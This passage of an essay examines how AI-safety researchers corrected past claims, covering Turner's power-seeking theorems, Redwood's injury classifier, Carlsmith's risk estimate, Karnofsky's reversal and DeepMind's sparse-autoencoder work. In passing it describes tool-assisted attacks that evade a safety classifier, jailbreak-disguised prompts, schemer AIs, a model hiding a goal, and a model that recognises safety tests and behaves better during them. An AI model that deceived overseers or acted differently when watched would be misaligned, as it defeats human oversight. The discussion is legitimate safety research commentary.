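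In a retrospective on his PhD the same year, Turner wrote that he wished he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner. His complaint at this point was about priorities. He asked readers to imagine someone writing in hindsight that AI alignment might not have been solved without his work on power-seeking, and he found this hard to believe. He later added that this test can be unfair, because describing any line of research this way can easily make it look small, but he thought it was fair here.

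One commenter disagreed, arguing that the community might build on Turner's formalism to design systems with little or no incentive to seek power. The commenter had also often pointed researchers at DeepMind to the first paper, and found that a formal paper from a major conference worked much better with them than Omohundro's original essay. That prestige is a benefit if the paper describes the risk fairly, but it makes the paper more misleading if it doesn't, and Turner was coming to think that the paper described reward wrongly.

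The first paper already makes the assumption in its abstract. In the 2021 conference version, Turner and colleagues describe the concern that agents might seek power "in pursuit of the objectives we specify for them". This wording equates the reward function designers choose with the goal the agent ends up with. In the introduction, they call optimal policies a reasonable way to formalise the idea of highly intelligent agents.

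Turner and his colleagues added a footnote at that point in the introduction when they revised the arXiv paper in January 2023. They state there that the paper assumes reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, and that this is sometimes roughly true, as in chess. The footnote discloses an assumption the argument depends on, but its opening is much milder than what Turner wrote elsewhere.

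He was blunter when he presented the sequel online, writing that the first paper "super strongly" made the mistake of treating reward as the agent's target. He said the sequel made the same mistake "less hard", partly because he had edited the paper since realising the error. He considered optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. He had also been reluctant to share the new result, because he thought common worries about AI systems that maximise utility were subtly misguided and feared adding to the confusion.

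But he did not disown either paper. He considered the first, with its new disclaimers, "at least passable" in its treatment of reward, and he was still proud of it. He thought the sequel was informative about decision-makers that care about things in the world, such as how many diamonds a decision leads to. He wrote that the sequel, unlike the first paper, had a chance of applying to realistic agents and training processes, and that it was better for explaining concerns about power-seeking to other machine-learning researchers.

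### The concession to Ngo

Turner also returned to his exchange with Richard Ngo, who had argued that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. Turner's original reply began with "I disagree." He kept the reply but added a paragraph above it saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that he himself had been "very wrong" to disagree. He called his failure to listen a serious error that had made his work much less impactful.

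The inserted paragraph is undated, but Turner probably wrote it between his change of mind about reward in 2022 and the 2024 memo. In it, he still believed that the theorems revealed interesting things about an agent's internal goals, as expressed in whatever concepts it uses to plan, but not much about optimal policies for a reward function. This is close to the position he took when presenting the sequel and hard to reconcile with his 2024 verdict.

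Turner's concession is unusually direct, and he identifies the objection that should have changed his mind earlier. It is in the middle of an old comment thread, so someone who read only the post or the papers would have missed it.

### The notice of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, Turner added a warning to the top of the post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He called the post beautiful, "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", and wrote that it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning. He expected it to harm readers' intuitions about alignment research unless they had already absorbed his essay on reward, which he recommended to anyone who was going to read only one of his alignment posts.

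Turner gives his reasons in a fuller version of the notice, on his post about the more general theorems. He writes that reward functions are not goals, that real-world systems do not have optimal policies, and that reward usually provides policy gradients, the calculations that determine how training adjusts the network.

The notice is a retraction, even though Turner stood by every theorem. The post had presented the mathematics as a reason to worry about advanced AI, and he now denied that it was much use for that purpose. He also told readers to expect harm to their intuitions, conceding Ngo's warning that such theorising could make people's reasoning worse.

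The notice came almost three and a half years after the first clarification. Kosoy and Shah could show that Turner had misread a theorem by pointing to a small environment where optimal behaviour did not lead to more power, and anyone who worked through it would get the same answer. Ngo's objection could not be settled this way, because no small example could show whether trained networks pursue reward. To accept it, Turner had to change his view of what reinforcement learning does, after he had built a thesis and two papers on the earlier view.

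The sequel had a caveat about reward by October 2022, and the first paper had one by January 2023. The post, which was written for people who did not want to work through the proofs, got one last. Even the mathematical correction took longer than the quick response in December 2019 suggests, because Turner needed another year to establish that the broader claim was false.

### The 2024 memo and the sequel paper

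Turner made his most sweeping retraction in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a lightly edited retreat memo he published in March 2024. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, which includes human extinction.) He argued that much of the alignment field rests on confused ideas, and traced one of them to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which says that reinforcement learning typically involves creating a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal. Turner called this nonsense and blamed it for misdirecting thousands of hours of his own work on power-seeking theorems. In his 2020 review, he had cited several hundred hours of that work as a sign of how much the theory had improved.

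In the memo, Turner mainly criticizes an argument that training is likely to produce a schemer, an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The argument is that many different goals would lead an AI to scheme and still score well in training, while relatively few would make it behave well for the right reasons. Turner quotes Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. A network trained on a sample of four-digit additions could answer the remaining ones in a vast number of ways, almost all of them wrong, yet networks do learn to add. Counting the possibilities is a poor guide to what training will produce, because training does not pick among them at random.

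Turner extended the criticism to his own work in a footnote. He called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because he had written two papers on them. He named both the first paper and its sequel, but gave no separate reason for including the sequel.

The reply about arithmetic does not refute the sequel directly, because Turner and Tadepalli do not assume that training picks a network at random. Their theorem is about what happens when the parameters of a training process change, given whatever biases the process has. If the process strongly favours some kinds of network, those biases already affect whether it is retargetable.

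We can apply the criticism better by shuffling the answers among the addition problems. Most shuffles leave no rule to learn, so a network that fits the data has to memorise it. Most versions of the training data therefore produce memorisation, but this is irrelevant to someone who trains a network on correct sums. The retargetability theorem likewise shows what happens for most shuffles of a parameter, while developers choose their training objectives deliberately. On this reading, the sequel's theorem is sound but covers the wrong collection of cases, which is close to Thorstad's objection.

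That still conflicts with what Turner had written about the sequel. When he presented it, he thought it might apply to realistic training processes and was a good way to communicate the risk. In the 2023 notice, he also recommended it as an improvement on the first paper because it moved away from optimal policies and treated reward functions more realistically. But the sequel still counts parameter settings, and Turner had not said before that counting was the problem, so in the memo he reversed his position on the sequel rather than just strengthening his earlier doubts. The notice is still at the top of the post and directs readers to the sequel, which Turner later called irrelevant.

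The two positions may be closer than they look in the footnote, which is partly a joke at Turner's own expense. "Has a shot" of being applicable is also a modest claim. The memo is mainly about language models that first learn to predict text and then receive a small amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Turner explicitly set aside systems trained to act autonomously. When a commenter asked about training an AI for a very long time on achieving outcomes in rich environments, until it pursued goals in many different situations, Turner replied that this could be a very bad idea, though he was not convinced that it would lead to disaster by default. The sequel seems most likely to be useful for systems of that kind, since changing the training objective could plausibly change the outcomes they pursue. Although the footnote rules out this use of the sequel, the memo's main argument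 leaves it open.

Turner withdrew the idea that existing arguments, including his own, showed power-seeking to be the likely result of ordinary training. He did not conclude that power-seeking was impossible or that AI was safe. He still worried about people building autonomous agents and giving them large-scale projects, about governments misusing AI, and about power and wealth becoming concentrated in opaque automated systems and the people who own them. He supported testing models for scheming, and rules that would require specific countermeasures if anyone observed an AI seeking power autonomously.

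When Turner presented the sequel, he approved of the first paper's more "doomy" tone about AI risk. In September 2024, he added a note to that remark saying that he no longer felt so pessimistic about technical alignment, and that most of the risk he still saw came from misuse.

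## Notices added to the original page

Turner's 2023 notice is at the top of the post it corrects, where new readers see it first, but it doesn't reach people who have already read the post or have a copy. An author can also put a notice beside the claim it corrects. But new readers may still get only part of the correction, because a notice is usually a sentence or two above thousands of unchanged words. They have to work out for themselves which numbers and arguments still hold.

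In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, added a notice after deciding that it had made an experiment sound too successful. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, added one the same year after deciding that he had underestimated the risk of an AI catastrophe.

### Redwood's injury classifier

On 5 May 2022, Redwood published a post about its first adversarial training project. In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail, and developers then train the model on those failures. Redwood hoped the technique would help with AI systems for which even one failure could be catastrophic, including systems that behave well in testing but act against their operators in rare situations.

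*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophes. The system received three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth without introducing an injury, defined as anything at least as bad as a cut or a bruise, including illness and death. One language model, trained further on fan fiction, proposed sentences. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that each one introduced an injury, and the system discarded any that scored above a threshold.

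The team trained a baseline classifier on passages that contractors had labelled, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each:

1. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored below 5%. This added 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, a much larger language model, paraphrased those passages. The team kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier and had people label them, which added 12,514 examples.
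3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This added 4,904 examples.

The team set the finished filter's threshold at about 0.2%. At that threshold, it rejected more than half of the proposed sentences, but human raters found the rest about as good as unfiltered ones.

About 2.4% of unfiltered sentences contained an injury. Redwood estimated the rate at 0.003% with the baseline classifier as a filter, and at 0.002% after adversarial training. The test set had only about 100,000 passages, so the last two figures differ by one missed injury. The revised paper reports two missed injuries for each classifier. The roughly thousandfold improvement therefore came from an ordinary classifier with a very strict threshold, before any adversarial training.

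Adversarial training made the classifier harder to deliberately fool. Contractors using the tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the baseline classifier and 26 minutes in the final one.

One commenter asked whether the project had worked. They had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough that nobody could find a failure without help, and thought a first doubling was probably much easier to get than later ones. Another reader was puzzled by this objection because they had thought adversarial training caused the thousandfold drop. A team member replied that they too had hoped for more and wished the post had addressed the question. They still considered the classifier quite robust in absolute terms, and guessed that someone without the tool would need at least several hours to find a clear failure.

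A commenter also objected to Redwood's cost comparison. Redwood had calculated that finding one failure of the baseline classifier by labelling random passages would cost about $10,000, while a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. The commenter pointed out that contractors deliberately looking for failures would do far better than random sampling even without the tool, and the team later agreed.

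### Redwood's notices and follow-up

Redwood added an update at the top of the post, calling the original tone "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results" and linking to a newer post. The update has no date, but Redwood mentions it in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published in September 2022, where the team also wrote that it regretted "giving a misleading impression of how much we accomplished".

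Redwood had originally aimed to build a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injury, and acknowledged that it had fallen well short. Random sampling still turned up failures. Adversarial training had not made them any rarer, and it had not eliminated blatant ones. A team member using the tool took about 40 minutes to construct a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier's estimated chance of an injury was 0.10%, low enough to pass the filter.

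The classifier had not even learned the examples from the final round. At an ordinary 50% cut-off, it classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites held back for validation as safe, although people had labelled 79% of the ones in the training set as injurious. Redwood thought its models were too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples.

The team also measured how quickly contractors could find failures without the tool. Ziegler and colleagues report these average times, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

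| | Baseline classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time in both cases, so the modest benefit reported in the first post held up. In the original comments, a team member had guessed that the tool made attacks about ten times faster. Redwood put the gain at a factor of two in the follow-up, but the averages in the table imply only 1.5 to 1.7. However, most of these failures were borderline, and Redwood expected the tool to help much more with blatant ones, which take many more substitutions to get past the classifier.

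Redwood attributed much of the disappointment to how it had run the project. It had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as they could while keeping the passage injurious, which encouraged ambiguous cases. In one example, a character's remark only hints that someone's throat was slit the day before. Training on passages like this exposed the classifier to few blatant injuries.

The team had also updated the model only once while collecting examples with the final tool, so contractors could keep using the same tricks. Redwood suspected that the classifier had partly learned to detect signs of an attack and classify such passages more conservatively. That would make it look more robust against the same kind of attack without making it safer elsewhere, so even the doubling may overstate what adversarial training achieved.

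The task was also a poor stand-in for the catastrophes that worried Redwood. A small classifier can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence. An AI that hacks its data centre and feeds its operators false information needs considerable skill, and it could avoid the catastrophe by not doing this. A larger model would have done better on the story task, but the team would have learned little about whether training can stop a capable AI from misusing its abilities.

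Redwood thought its own mistakes could explain the results and still considered adversarial training one of the most promising approaches. It planned to continue with simpler tasks that a computer could check automatically. The follow-up therefore corrected Redwood's account of how much the project had achieved, without retracting the case for the research.

### What Redwood changed and what it left

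Redwood added another notice in the middle of the original post, above its answers to three questions about method. The team wrote that the questions were subtler than it had thought and that it "no longer completely stand[s] by" its claims there, but it did not specify which ones.

Anyone who reads only the notice will know to be cautious about all three answers but not why. The later texts offer some clues. The team argued in the original post that filtering a generator's output was probably good enough, without using reinforcement learning to make the generator itself highly reliable. In the follow-up, it suggested that a generator would have been a better end product than a classifier. The original post also dismissed training a model to find failures as too unpromising to try. In the revised paper, Ziegler and colleagues mention an unsuccessful attempt to do this and suggest that better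 methods might work.

Redwood left the rest of the original post unchanged, and still describes the trained classifiers there as "significantly harder to break" and the work as progress towards techniques that may substantially reduce the risk of a deceptive AI. The comparison between $10,000 and $8 also remains, and the objection to it appears only in the comments. The notice at the top covers the post's tone but not this problem with its substance.

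Redwood revised the paper more thoroughly. The original abstract featured the drop from 2.4% to 0.003% and described the increase in robustness as significant. In the November 2022 version, the team removed both and gave the times with and without the tool instead. This emphasizes what adversarial training changed and lets readers judge whether a doubling is a lot.

The team also added a small check on how serious the remaining failures were. One researcher rated ten passages per classifier from 1 to 10 without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The passages that fooled the more heavily trained classifiers seemed somewhat less blatant. The worst in the baseline sample was about a character who had lost a hand, while the worst in the final sample only implied that someone's father had died. But the team reported that its own researchers had constructed more blatant failures than the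 contractors had.

The paper still lists, as one of its contributions, that conservative thresholds allow "a high degree of worst-case reliability" on this task. That is hard to reconcile with the follow-up, where Redwood Research denied having produced a classifier that was "actually adversarially robust". A classifier that rarely fails on random passages may still fail when someone is trying to make it fail.

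### Carlsmith's estimate of the risk

Carlsmith released his report in April 2021 and announced it on the EA Forum in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He divided the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The argument concerns AI systems that are highly capable, make plans to achieve goals and understand how gaining power would help them.

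| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% |
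| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for catastrophes that did not fit all six.

Joe Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%, and the arXiv version of his report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), includes a note about the change in three places. In the abstract, under the label "May 2022 update", he wrote that his estimate "has gone up, and is now at >10%". The note appears again in the introduction and at the start of the section on probabilities, where he specified that the new figure is for a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The arXiv version dates from June 2022, a month after the note, so people who first found the report there probably saw both the old and new estimates.

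Carlsmith had already announced the change in a talk to a Harvard student group in March 2022. His slide showed the numbers from April 2021, but he told the audience he had since become more worried, especially about premises two to five. His estimate was now "something above 10%", though he had not settled on new figures. He also worried that splitting the argument into so many steps had biased the result downwards, because anyone reluctant to be very confident in any single step gets a lower total as steps are added.

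A commenter on the 2021 announcement had raised the same concern and objected that a 5% risk implies 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen. Carlsmith replied that not splitting an argument into separate premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. To reduce the possible bias, he had included an appendix that restated the argument with three premises and also in terms of the chance that things go well.

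He left these calculations unchanged when he added the notes. The six probabilities still multiply to 5%, the three-premise version still gives about 5%, and the optimistic versions still give about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Readers of the notes can tell that the total is out of date, but not which premises changed. Small changes would be enough. Raising premises two to five to 85%, 55%, 75% and 50%, and leaving the others alone, gives about 11%. Many other combinations would give the same total but have different implications for what to do about the risk. Someone who thinks alignment is harder than expected has reason to fund different work from someone who has lost confidence in governments' ability to respond.

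One number changed without a notice beside it. In the comments on the announcement, Carlsmith wrote that pessimistic and optimistic values for the premises gave totals from 0.1% to 40%, but the footnote in the arXiv version has roughly 1% to 40%. This range matters less than the headline estimate, but a reader comparing the old comments with the current text could easily think that someone had misquoted the report.

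### Where the new estimate appears

Carlsmith edited the 2021 announcement to add links to the arXiv, video and audio versions, but did not mention the new, higher estimate there. The announcement never stated the old estimate, although commenters below it debated whether 5% was too low. Someone who reads only that discussion will miss the correction, which appears in the arXiv version.

*Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2023) presents a text less than half as long as the original report, prepared for an Oxford University Press collection. In its conclusion, Carlsmith put the risk at "greater than 10%", this time as the chance that he would live to see humanity permanently disempowered. The text itself contains the new figure, so readers don't have to reconcile it with an older one.

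An author's notice doesn't update summaries that other people have already written, though it can inform later ones. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah compared his own estimate of about 4% with "Joe's 5%", and the podcast version still has that comparison. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary posted on the EA Forum after the change, gives the original 5% and adds that Carlsmith raised it a year later.

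### A weaker finding and a stronger warning

Redwood gave no new figure in its notice but linked to a detailed explanation, where readers can find evidence that supports the more modest description of the project. Carlsmith included a new figure and a date, which makes his notice easier to quote, but he did not explain in it why he had changed his mind.

That makes Carlsmith's correction harder to assess. He may have found better arguments for the premises, decided that his method had biased the total, or moved towards the views of those around him. In the report he acknowledged that the people he talked to most about these issues were "*heavily* selected for being concerned about them", and that he found it difficult to correct for this. He had also written that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations seemed most important at the time.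 The new estimate is above that range, so it probably reflects more than ordinary fluctuation, but it is no easier to verify than the original 5%.

Carlsmith's notice is better placed than Redwood's because it is in the abstract, which databases and search results can reproduce, so people who never open the report may still see it. Redwood's notices appear only on the forum page. Someone who finds the paper directly must rely on the revised abstract, which describes the results more cautiously but does not mention that Redwood had once oversold them.

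## Separate essays announcing a change of mind

Carlsmith and Redwood had room in their notices for little more than a new number or a milder description. Authors who want to explain a change of mind at length usually write a separate essay, as Redwood did in its follow-up post and Turner did in his 2024 memo. There they can describe the old view, explain what changed and admit any remaining doubts. The essay can get its own readers and votes, but it leaves the old page unchanged. If it is on another website, LessWrong doesn't list a pingback under the original.

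When an essay gives the author's full reasons for a change of mind, readers can judge whether the author misread the evidence available at the time or responded to evidence that arrived later. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the author's other work, because an error casts doubt on the reasoning behind it, while someone who updates on new evidence may have reasoned well both times. The two cases are often hard to tell apart, because an author can also fail to look for evidence that was easy to get.

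### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, when he published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong in 2012. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted to work out how to make a superintelligent AI "Friendly", meaning that its goals would be compatible with human ones. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the institute. Karnofsky declined to recommend it, and thought that withholding money would probably help its mission more than donating.

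Karnofsky thought the institute's plan would be extremely dangerous even if it went well. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if its staff wrote what they considered an airtight argument that their AI was Friendly, had 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check it, and then switched the AI on. His reason was that the world's safety would depend on a complicated theory that nobody had tested by experiment.

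He also thought the institute was ignoring a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide. Tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data, but a tool explains the result to its user, while an agent carries out the action itself. Programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all existing software, so Karnofsky expected general AI to work as a tool by default. Such a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone, and could even help people design a safe agent.

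His remaining objection was that the institute's scenario required too many specific things to happen, including a sudden jump from specialised programs to an AI far better than humans at everything. He thought that if specialised tools transformed the world first, a theory of Friendliness worked out beforehand would probably be useless. He was more than 90% confident that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would end up seeming nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

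Karnofsky had doubts about the organisation too. It had few impressive endorsements and had done little to test itself against measurable goals. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He rejected the argument that the stakes justified a donation even if the chance of success was tiny. But he already considered reducing the risk of human extinction a fairly promising area for philanthropy.

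The institute disputed some of this. In the first paragraph, Karnofsky quoted its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, who had read a draft. Muehlhauser thought some of the complaints were correct and the others, including the objection about tools, were wrong but not yet clearly answered in the institute's writing.

Commenters supplied some of the missing answers. A system administrator described writing a program that answers a question, then letting it act with as little human input as possible once its answers are reliable. On this account, people turn tools into agents to save themselves work. Another commenter argued that calling an advanced AI a tool would not make its mathematics much easier to get right, so a design mistake could be about as disastrous as one in an agent.

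### Karnofsky's reversal in 2016

On 6 September 2016, Karnofsky published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* on the blog of Open Philanthropy, where he then worked and which had grown out of a GiveWell project. Open Philanthropy's summary also appeared on the EA Forum, and he posted a longer version, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, as a personal Google document. He had been sceptical about funding work on AI risk but now advocated it, and his change of mind was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to take on the work.

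His most important change of mind was about why experts were silent. In 2012 he had assumed that any topic this important would have a community of experts. Since few people with relevant credentials endorsed the institute's arguments, he inferred that the experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to publish them. His best guess was that the counterarguments concerned the difference between tools and agents, an idea that his friends in technical fields often found intuitive.

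Karnofsky began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed mostly uninterested in the institute's concerns, but didn't necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss them. He had skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before publication, found its message very similar to the institute's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it got a lot of positive attention, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that aligning AI with human values was a problem. Karnofsky saw no researcher use his argument about tools against the book. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico then convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise.

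Karnofsky also lost confidence in tools for technical reasons. Reinforcement learning seemed to make effective agents easier to build than effective tools. He had counted on users being able to inspect a tool's reasoning, but reinforcement learning and deep learning both made it very hard to see how a system reached its conclusions. He still thought the tool approach had some potential. His expectation that AI would work as a tool by default has not held up well. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) lists agentic behaviour among the important things researchers now need to understand about AI models.

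Karnofsky did not retract all of his 2012 critique, so someone who knows only that he changed his mind could easily discard an argument he never took back. He did not withdraw his objection to donating based on a tiny chance, and he credited MIRI with fixing some of the organisational problems he had criticised. His account of his views on AI did not revisit the danger of relying on an untested proof of Friendliness. That objection had always been a reason to fear advanced AI, so it fits his later position at least as well as his earlier one.

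Karnofsky linked to the 2012 post several times in the longer essay, but the text of the post doesn't mention his change of mind. Its only dated update is from September 2012 and links to replies by Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky. He had published the critique only on LessWrong because he believed everyone interested would see it there. Those readers had to follow his later writing elsewhere to learn that he had reversed his position. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, now lists the 2016 essay under an editor's note that some content may be outdated.

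Karnofsky didn't think he had been "mistaken", by which he meant roughly that he could easily have changed his mind sooner, or had held his views out of stubbornness, faulty logic or a failure to understand the other side. He attributed the change mainly to new observations, but acknowledged that other people had learned more than he had with comparable time and effort, and had rationally disagreed with him.

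Karnofsky's account is partly convincing. The reaction to *Superintelligence* and the conference both came after 2012, and he had written in the original post that better endorsements might change his mind. His prediction about tools was a reasonable guess given the software of the time, although the system administrator's objection did not depend on later advances in machine learning. His inference from experts' silence looks more like an error. He could have asked more AI researchers in 2012 to find out whether they had good counterarguments, and he gave their supposed reasons a lot of weight before he knew what they were.

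### DeepMind's bet on sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, reconsidered its research programme on sparse autoencoders. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that concepts often correspond to directions, meaning particular combinations of these numbers, but they don't know in advance which directions matter. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to learn a large set of directions and rebuild the activations using only a few of them at a time. Researchers hoped that each learned direction, called a latent, would match a concept people recognise. Anthropic, for example, found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge and strengthened it until its chatbot mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

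In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and study how they work. It also released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that this took about 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing as training GPT-3. The method became a craze. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the commentator agarriga attributes much of this to Nanda's charisma and the number of excited young people he was mentoring.

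The team showed its optimism mainly in what it chose to work on and release. Its written claims were more modest, so its older posts contained no obvious sentence to correct. In the 2024 update, the team told readers to expect some of the results to be wrong and to treat them like ideas a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

### The test and its results

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Nanda, announced their team's change of direction in March 2025 in *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check sparse autoencoders' latents against, so the team tested whether the autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests. Some of these requests were disguised with jailbreaks, text that gets a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

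The competing method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. The team expected a probe to do well on familiar prompts but thought it might rely on accidental patterns in the training data. A classifier limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on such patterns, so it should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

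The team trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous instruction. The score was the chance that a classifier ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect classifier would get 1.

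The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A classifier that used a single latent could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 latents fitted the training data and handled new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected it to have an advantage. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

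The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations. These performed worse than probes on the original activations, by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. After the extra training on chat data, the gaps were 0.0024 and 0.039. The autoencoders were evidently discarding information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the training data. A latent that seemed to respond to question marks was among the best at separating the two classes, which led the team to notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before comparing the autoencoders with the linear probe. The probe also benefited from the cleaner data, so the results slightly understate how useful the autoencoders were.

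Smith and colleagues did not think this experiment alone justified a change of direction. They also relied on parallel work. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), for example, found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods matched sparse autoencoders at several tasks where the autoencoders had first looked promising, such as finding accidental patterns in data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers describe being repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative. The two projects are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

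The team decided to stop giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. It speculated that the field had invested too much in them, but did not call them useless or tell everyone else to stop. It planned to keep using them where they helped and to explore other subjects, such as models deliberately trained to deceive. It might return to the method if someone solved its main problems.

### Objections to the test

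Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disagreed about what the experiment showed. He argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not produce better classifiers. The prediction that it would depended on a further assumption, that a classifier is more accurate on unfamiliar cases if it uses only a few sensible concepts. If that assumption is false, the result is a reason to expect less from interpretability in general and is only weak evidence about sparse autoencoders in particular.

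Another commenter suggested that a model might have its own concept that differs slightly from harmful intent. An autoencoder could find that concept correctly and still lose to a probe trained on human labels. Smith and colleagues had already written that they had become much more confused about whether even an ideal sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

Nanda replied to Marks that he had changed his mind because of a combination of failures at other practical tasks, known defects in the method, and difficulty finding good uses for it. He also argued that if people justify sparse autoencoders on practical grounds, the method should help with tasks they care about, such as this one. This is a good defence of the decision to work on something else, since a probe takes much less compute and did better, whatever the reason. The argument doesn't address Marks's point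 about what the latents represent.

### What the team has said since

LessWrong's moderators curated the report, giving it extra publicity. Later in 2025, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had written it "slightly provocatively" to help shift the field's attention, and that people had often misread it as saying that sparse autoencoders were terrible or didn't work. He had once thought they could be a game changer, but now considered them fairly useful, mainly for discovering things that researchers didn't know to look for.

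His favourite example was a contest in which Marks and others trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked teams of researchers to find it. A team with access to a sparse autoencoder won easily. But Marks commented under the DeepMind report that searching the training data by meaning had also worked well, so even this success is less distinctive than it first seemed.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in its research on sparse autoencoders. It had measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations using few latents, but didn't know how accurate they had to be to be useful. The team felt it had learned little about whether sparse autoencoders could make activations readable in general in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*,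 an early paper that helped popularise the method. It thought it would have progressed much faster with practical tests.

The team added a more recent example from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 model often recognised safety tests and behaved better during them. Researchers partly suppressed this recognition by subtracting a direction from the model's activations. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts rather than from sparse autoencoders. The day after the post appeared, Nanda gave a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, in which he presented the change as a move from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific safety problems.

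Researchers elsewhere have continued to use sparse autoencoders. A June 2026 contribution to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes them as having become "a valuable tool". Nanda could agree with that, since he objected to how much of the field's effort they took up.

The March report reads mostly as an update on new evidence, while the December post admits an error, and both descriptions are fair. Trying sparse autoencoders was a reasonable risk in 2024, when they might have made many other problems easier and nobody had shown that they wouldn't. The team's mistake was to delay comparing them with a simpler method. Linear probes were already well established and took little compute, and the main experiment needed autoencoders for only one layer of one model, so the team could have run something like it before committing so much work. Published work offered little warning, though. *Are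 Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that there were surprisingly few negative results, and that the promising results each came from studying a single example, with comparisons of varying rigour.

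## Self-reviews and the annual ballot

Karnofsky and the DeepMind team chose when to announce that they had changed their minds, but LessWrong's annual review gives authors a regular time to do so. LessWrong likens the process to peer review. An author with second thoughts can publish them while other people are rereading the post and deciding how to vote on it.

### What the review asks of authors

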